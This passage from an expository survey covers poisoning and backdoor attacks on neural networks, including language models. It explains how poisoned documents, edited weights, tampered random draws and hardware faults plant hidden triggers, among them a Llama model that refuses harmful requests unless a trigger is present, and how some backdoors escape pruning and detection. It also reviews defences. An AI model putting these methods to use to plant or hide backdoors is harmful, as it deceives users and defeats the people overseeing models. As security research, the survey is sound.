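At a bad global minimum, the clean gradient is already zero, so λ can be zero and the attacker needs no poison to satisfy the gradient condition. Liu's networks came close to this under plain SGD, since they classified every training image correctly and moved little from the bad start. Grosse's silenced layers also satisfy the condition without poison, because their weights receive no gradient from any training image. Training on clean data helps keep a model at such weights once it is there, so the attacker's difficulty is getting it there.

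Liu's method deals with this by training on wrong labels in advance. In effect, the victim starts from weights that data poisoning has already changed. Searching the victim's dataset for bad examples would find nothing, because the poisoned examples were never in it.

A poisoner could try to imitate this by including bad examples only in the first few epochs, but that requires control over when SGD sees each example. Someone who only adds images to a public dataset doesn't have that control. Their poisoned examples contribute to the loss throughout training, so they can keep doing harm, but the victim can also find them.

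Weight decay makes it harder to keep training at the bad minimum. In the one-weight case, if the weight at the minimum is 10 and the penalty is Liu's 0.0005, weight decay adds 0.0005 × 10 = 0.005 to a gradient that was zero. If a poison example can contribute an opposing gradient of size 1, the attacker needs a poison share of about 0.5% to keep the weight in place. That share is small, but an attacker who controls only the starting weights can't add any poison.

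### When data can match false updates

A participant in federated learning who sends false updates can influence the weights in every round, as poisoned examples do. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that false updates can always match the effect of poisoned data, because the attacker can train on the poisoned data and send the result. It is less clear that poisoned data can always match false updates, since a false update can contain any numbers, while an update computed from poisoned data has to be the gradient of some example.

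Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved the reverse for a type of federated learning in which each participant has a personal model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared one. "Byzantine" means that a participant may send anything. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- Each participant's loss is convex.
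- The learning rate is constant.
- The attacker's false updates settle down to a fixed value.
- A participant who supplies enough honest data ends up with a personal model close to the one that produced the data's labels.

Under these conditions, if false updates can bring the shared model to a target, some dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The proof first replaces the false updates with a false personal model that has the same effect on the shared model. The attacker then uses that false model to label a large number of inputs. By the fourth condition, honest training on these examples produces nearly the same personal model, and so nearly the same effect on the shared model.

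In an experiment on MNIST, an attacker used 2,000 examples against 60,000 honest ones to make a linear classifier label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. For linear regression, a single example is enough, which is consistent with squared error having unlimited gradients. But the example's size has to grow with the number of participants and its label with the square of that number, so a basic check for outliers could catch it. The attacker could instead use examples of normal size, but would need very many of them.

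Whether the attack works also depends on the type of penalty. With a penalty on the squared distance between the personal and shared models, the attacker's pull on the shared model has no limit. When Farhadkhani and colleagues used the plain distance instead, which limits each participant's pull, the attack on the shared MNIST model failed.

Deep networks generally don't meet the fourth condition. If two neurons in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, so data labelled by the network can't identify one set of weights. The proof therefore doesn't apply to deep networks, but poisoning could still be effective against them, because an attacker who wants low accuracy doesn't need the victim to end up with a specific set of weights.

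The result does apply if the victim trains only the last layer of a network and keeps the others fixed, as people often do with downloaded models. The last layer is then a linear model, although the attacker still has to find images that produce the right inputs to it. This is the clearest case in which poisoned data and false updates are equivalent. But with weight decay, the layer's starting weights matter very little in the long run, so an attacker would gain little by tampering with them.

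### Turning false gradients into images

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* tests the question experimentally for deep networks. Its attacker computes a harmful gradient, then adjusts an image's pixels until the gradient the image produces resembles the harmful one. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, while the gradient has one for every parameter of the network.

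The experiment gives both attackers the same access to make the comparison fair. Each sees the current weights at every step, has a separate set of similar images, and can add new poison to every batch. This is far more than an ordinary poisoner can do, and much closer to how a dishonest federated participant can interfere during training.

The most successful attack takes the average gradient of the attacker's own clean images and shifts each component by a multiple of its normal spread. When the attacker sent such gradients directly, making up 1% of the batch kept a small convolutional network at 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, with either SGD or Adam. When the attacker instead sent images built to produce such gradients, 1% made training diverge in three of four SGD runs. At that share, images built to reverse the average gradient, or to turn it at right angles, slowed SGD only slightly,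 although both attacks had also reduced accuracy to 10% when the gradients were sent directly.

The poisoned images did much less damage when the network was trained with Adam. Without poison, the network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, in epoch 4. When poison made up 20% of each batch, the best accuracy was still between 61.2% and 62.5%, depending on the attack, but the network didn't reach it until between epochs 17 and 34, so the main effect was a delay. The attack also became weaker when the images had to stay close to real ones.

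The experiment shows that poisoned images can sometimes do as much harm to a deep network as false gradients, but less reliably. This harm is also easier to notice than the harm from Liu's bad start, because a run that diverges produces a useless model.

### Poison and false updates in large federated systems

The attacker's access is much more limited in practice. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compare the two attacks in simulations of federated learning on a very large number of phones or similar devices. They consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data on up to 0.1% of devices, or to control the updates from up to 0.01%. The server simply averages the updates in these results:

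| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of devices | False updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

False updates did more harm than poisoned data with a tenth as many devices. The paper gives conflicting results for a third dataset, FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters. The introduction reports a drop of 10 points from false updates and 2 from poisoned data, but the results section reports a drop of about 2 points from false updates and 5 from poisoned data.

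The losses are small mainly because the server picks only a few devices in each round, so most rounds include no attacker. But Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, which may hide some of the damage. Against plain averaging, their attacker can multiply a false update by as much as 10²⁰, which ruins the model as soon as the server picks a device the attacker controls. The highest accuracy may come from before that round, and a service that always used the latest model would do much worse.

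Simple limits remove most of the difference between the attacks. If the server shrinks every update above a set size, both attacks lower accuracy by at most one point at these shares of devices. Even without this limit, poisoned data is weak as long as no device can contribute too many examples. The strongest poisoning runs on CIFAR-10 gave the attacker 50,000 mislabelled images, when an average honest device had 50. When each device was limited to 100 times the average number of examples, poisoning had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 or FEMNIST, even when the attacker controlled the data on 1% of devices.

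## Backdoors planted through data and through weights (2017 to 2026)

Unlike the attacker in the federated experiments, who wanted accuracy to fall, an attacker who plants a backdoor wants it to stay the same, so the victim learns much less from a test set.

### What test accuracy can reveal

Suppose Alice's model should reach 90% accuracy and an attack lowers it to 85%. A test on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so she will measure close to 85%. She will miss the attack only if she doesn't know what accuracy to expect and assumes the task is hard. If the attack plants a backdoor instead, she will measure about 90%, as she should. The test can expose the backdoor only if a test image contains the trigger. If one natural image in a million does, the chance that 10,000 test images include one is about 1%, and that image would add only one error to the thousand she already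 expects.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another firm to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the firm could build in a rule that approves any loan if the requested amount ends in certain digits, and then sell those digits to applicants.

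Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. This figure means little without the accuracy on clean inputs, since a model that assigns every input to that class has a success rate of 100%.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoors to deep learning in *BadNets* (2017). Their victim outsources training, so the attacker could have changed the weights in any way. But Hong, Carlini and Kurakin point out in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that the attack instead poisons the training data, with a small fixed pattern as the trigger.

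Later studies usually stated the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which makes the attack look impractical for large language models. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Poisoning 0.1% of that data would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data, and repeated every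 run with three seeds, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high for text that is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 meant a noticeable loss of quality. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of more than 20 while the effect stayed about the same.

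The two-weight model used earlier, which multiplies (x₁, x₂) by (w₁, w₂), suggests a reason. Let x₂ be 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The clean examples are all (1, 0) with the answer 1, so they keep w₁ at 1 and never change w₂. Suppose w₂ starts at 0 and the poison examples are (1, 1) with the answer −1. The attacker then needs w₂ to reach −2. If the learning rate is 0.1 and enough clean examples come between the poison ones to return w₁ to 1, each poison example moves w₂ a tenth of the remaining distance to −2. After 22 of them, w₂ is about −1.8 and the model outputs −0.8 when the input contains the trigger. The result is the same whether a thousand or a million clean examples come in between.

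Indiscriminate poisoning has no such unopposed direction. Clean examples counteract it, so it needs a certain share of the data. Souly and colleagues explain their result differently, suggesting that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean data. Both explanations could be right.

In real language models, unlike in the two-weight model, the trigger and ordinary text share many weights. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again determined success, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. But when they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples across batches, but they could not explain the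 pattern.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned ones, and the model still refused when a similar phrase replaced the trigger.

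These experiments don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more poisoned data. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to much larger models is an extrapolation, though nothing in the trend suggests that diluting the poison with more clean data would protect them.

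### Editing the weights of a finished model

Hong and colleagues planted backdoors without any training. The attacker has a trained model and can change its weights but not its architecture. The attacker doesn't need the training data, only 50 to 250 similar examples to see how the neurons respond. Many neurons in a trained network contribute little to its answers. The attack makes some of them respond strongly to the trigger and connects them to the class the attacker chose.

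Hong and colleagues tested backdoors planted by editing weights on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces, using four network architectures. The backdoors worked on at least 96% of inputs with the trigger, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 3 percentage points at most. Editing took a few minutes for most networks and about an hour for the largest. They also planted backdoors by poisoning 5% to 20% of the training images, and the success rates were similar.

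Fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove the backdoors. After five epochs, the attack's success rate had fallen by up to about 11 points in the edited models and up to 16 in the poisoned ones. The edited neurons output zero on clean images, so clean fine-tuning gives their weights no gradient. Grosse's attack rearranged weights to exploit the same property of ReLU, but did so to stop a network from learning rather than to preserve a backdoor already in it.

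The fine-pruning defence removes the filters that clean images activate least and then fine-tunes the rest. After fine-pruning, edited backdoors had a success rate 9 to 27 points higher than poisoned ones on house numbers, but 5 to 17 points lower on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues nevertheless believe that no defence can find every backdoor in arbitrary weights, just as no program can find every backdoor in compiled software. They suggest that a firm that trains a model for someone else should prove that it followed the agreed procedure, but acknowledge that such proofs are not yet efficient.

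### Triggers that survive fine-tuning

An attacker who publishes pre-trained weights has less control, because the victim will fine-tune them. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, the attacker does not know the learning rate or optimizer the victim will use. The attacker has the victim's fine-tuning data in one set of experiments and only public data for a similar task in another.

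The attack has the two-level form described earlier. It uses only the first step of fine-tuning, rather than simulating the whole process, and penalizes weights where the fine-tuning gradient would undo the backdoor. The triggers are rare words. A language model stores a separate list of numbers for each word, and the list for a word absent from the fine-tuning data receives almost no gradient.

The table shows the results for BERT with the strongest version of the attack. The success rate is the share of texts that the triggers moved into the attacker's class. The last two columns give accuracy for the sentiment task and F1 for the other tasks. F1 is a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

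| Task | Attacker's data | Success rate | Score, attacked weights | Score, clean weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Victim's own | 100% | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Similar | 100% | 92.2–92.4 | 92.9 |
| Offensive language | Victim's own | 100% | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Offensive language | Similar | 96.7–100% | 80.7–80.9 | 80.2 |
| Spam | Victim's own | 57.8% | 98.8 | 99.0 |
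| Spam | Similar | 60.5% | 68.8 | 99.0 |

In the first five rows, the user would see nothing wrong. In the last row, the score fell by 30 points, so the attack failed as a backdoor even though it worked on most of the triggered messages. The spam in this dataset is very easy to recognize, which probably makes it hard for a few added words to outweigh the rest of the text.

Company names could also serve as triggers. In one test, adding the name of a chosen technology company to negative reviews made the model classify every one as positive, and its accuracy on clean reviews was still 92%.

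Weight decay did not help the victim. With a penalty of 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.00002, it would shrink a weight by only about two millionths in 10,000 steps, so this result is weak evidence about the much stronger decay that rescued Liu's networks. Raising the learning rate to 0.00005 lowered the attack's success rate on sentiment from 100% to 65%, but also lowered clean accuracy by about two points. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* also describes a simple check that adds each word in the vocabulary to some sample texts and counts how often the prediction changes. Rare words that change it very often stand out. The check worked well on sentiment and offensive language, but it would miss a trigger made of several words.

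### Faults during training

*FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who tampers with the hardware while it trains a network. This attacker can't change the data, but can see which image the network is processing and force chosen ReLU neurons to output zero. After training, the attacker also has to read some of the weights.

The faults zero the outputs of some neurons, but only on half the images from one class. The network seems to learn that zero outputs from these neurons are a sign of that class. The attacker then calculates an image that makes the same neurons output zero without any fault. Because the other half of the images are processed without faults, the network's accuracy on the class stays normal. Yuan's sample dropping attack also zeroes outputs for one class, but on every image, so the network never learns to recognize that class.

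Breier and colleagues simulated the faults in software and tested only small networks on MNIST. In a fully connected network, they attacked between a tenth and all of the 128 neurons in the first layer. They report success rates from 60% to 100% with as few as 25 neurons. Accuracy on ordinary digits was between 96.9% and 98%, compared with 97.3% without an attack. In a convolutional network, the success rate was 66% when they attacked a fifth of the neurons and 100% when they attacked two fifths. When they attacked more, they could not find an image that met all the conditions.

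Each of these rates comes from about a dozen images, so 66% means 8 out of 12. The images look like noisy icons, not digits, and the attacker has to calculate each one. If the owner retrains the network without faults, the weights change and the attacker loses control. The attack requires considerable access, and the simulations don't show that anyone could place the faults accurately enough on a real training server.

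### Traces in the weights

However an attacker plants a backdoor, it ends up in the weights, so a defender can look for it there even if the poisoned data is gone. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Some of the attacks use triggers that people can't see, while others make the network's internal response to a triggered image resemble its response to a clean one. Both kinds still concentrated the backdoor in a few prominent neurons, and defences that prune or adjust such neurons could easily weaken these attacks.

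An attacker who controls training can counter this by spreading the backdoor across the network. Xu and colleagues' attack, Grond, does so by repeatedly pruning the most suspicious neurons while it plants the backdoor. They report that on CIFAR-10, part of ImageNet and a set of traffic signs, Grond resisted the defences better than all 12 earlier attacks. Adding the pruning step to most of the earlier attacks made them harder to remove too. The traces therefore result from how those attacks work, and not every backdoor has to leave them.

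### Tampering only with the random draws

Experiments like these can only show that a backdoor escapes the defences tried against it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no practical test can detect their backdoor. The attacker leaves the training algorithm and data unchanged and alters only the random numbers, as Grosse's attacker does.

The proof covers a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which has one hidden layer. It draws the weights g and offset b of each hidden neuron at random and never trains them. Training sets only the output weights w. The network's answer is the sign of

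w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

where g·x means multiplying the weights by the inputs and adding up the results. Moving a cosine along by half a turn reverses its sign. The attacker draws the hidden weights so that adding one secret pattern to the input moves every cosine by about half a turn. If the two terms of a small network are 1.6 and −0.3, their sum is 1.3 and the answer is positive. With the secret pattern added, they become about −1.6 and 0.3, and the answer is negative. This works for any input, whatever output weights the training produced.

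The tampered weights look like draws from a normal distribution, except that their projections onto one secret direction cluster around evenly spaced values. Finding this pattern without knowing the direction is a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about short vectors in lattices. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends on those lattice problems being hard.

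"Undetectable" here means that no algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the network can do more than negligibly better than guessing whether the network is clean, even given the architecture, all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. This holds if the lattice problems are hard. The guarantee concerns growth with size, so it doesn't establish how much computing it would take to find the backdoor in a particular small network. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which instead assumes that a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random graph is hard to find.

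Grosse's rearrangement also leaves the mean and variance of the weights unchanged, but it is easy to detect by comparison. It shows up in the row means, which are projections of the weights onto an obvious direction to check, the one that counts every pixel equally. The attack has to put its pattern in that direction because it must silence neurons on ordinary images. A backdoor doesn't have to affect ordinary images, so its pattern can lie in a direction that only the attacker knows.

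An attack that lowers accuracy cannot be undetectable in the strict sense, because a user could detect it efficiently by training several networks from the tampered starting weights and several from honest ones, then comparing their accuracy. The user may not want to pay for the extra training, but cryptography does not prevent this test.

Alice can also defeat an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers herself, or that several independent servers could generate them together. Alice's other remedy, shuffling the hidden weights before anyone trains the output layer, should also scatter the secret pattern, though she would never know whether there had been one. The statistical tests in RNGGuard would not help, because they are efficient algorithms, and the proof rules out detection by any efficient algorithm.

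The result has two important limits. First, the hidden layer stays fixed, whereas SGD normally changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. Second, the secret pattern is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input with and without it can subtract one from the other to find the pattern and use the backdoor too.

They do have a construction that survives further training, but it is easier to detect. It adds a check for a digital signature to any existing classifier. Someone who can only query the model cannot find an input on which it misbehaves, but someone who reads the weights may be able to see the check. To protect the check from further training, they prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs and has a gradient of zero for any loss. Gradient descent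 then doesn't change the network, though weight decay presumably still would, because it shrinks the weights directly.

Such a network would pass every test of its outputs but be impossible to fine-tune. This is too crude for an attack on accuracy, since the user would notice that the loss never moves. It is better suited to an attacker who has planted a backdoor, because the model already does its job and the victim may not need to change it much.

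### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a secret

Kaneko (2026) argues in the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data can't get this kind of protection. Suppose the attacker trains a model on examples labelled by a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it equally well. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 5% of other inputs, the defender's copy makes the same errors and is right 95% of the time. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker's model, so the backdoor won't work.

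This argument does not apply to Goldwasser's backdoor, because the secret enters through the random numbers. Nor does it apply to a secret that an attacker writes directly into the weights. The two routes differ because no amount of poisoned labels can substitute for access to the random numbers or the weights.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under one rule, an input was a trigger if the number in a secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Under that rule, the attacker's models memorized part of the training set, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on it, but neither side's models did better than guessing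 on new inputs.

The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and getting them is often the hardest part. Kaneko also tried to recover examples from the attacked model with an existing search method, using triggers made of several words that all had to appear together. For triggers of three to eight words, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples as with correct labels, and for triggers of ten words, most attempts failed. The argument also doesn't cover poisoned images that an attacker has optimized against a secret, because the secret then affects the inputs as well as the labels.
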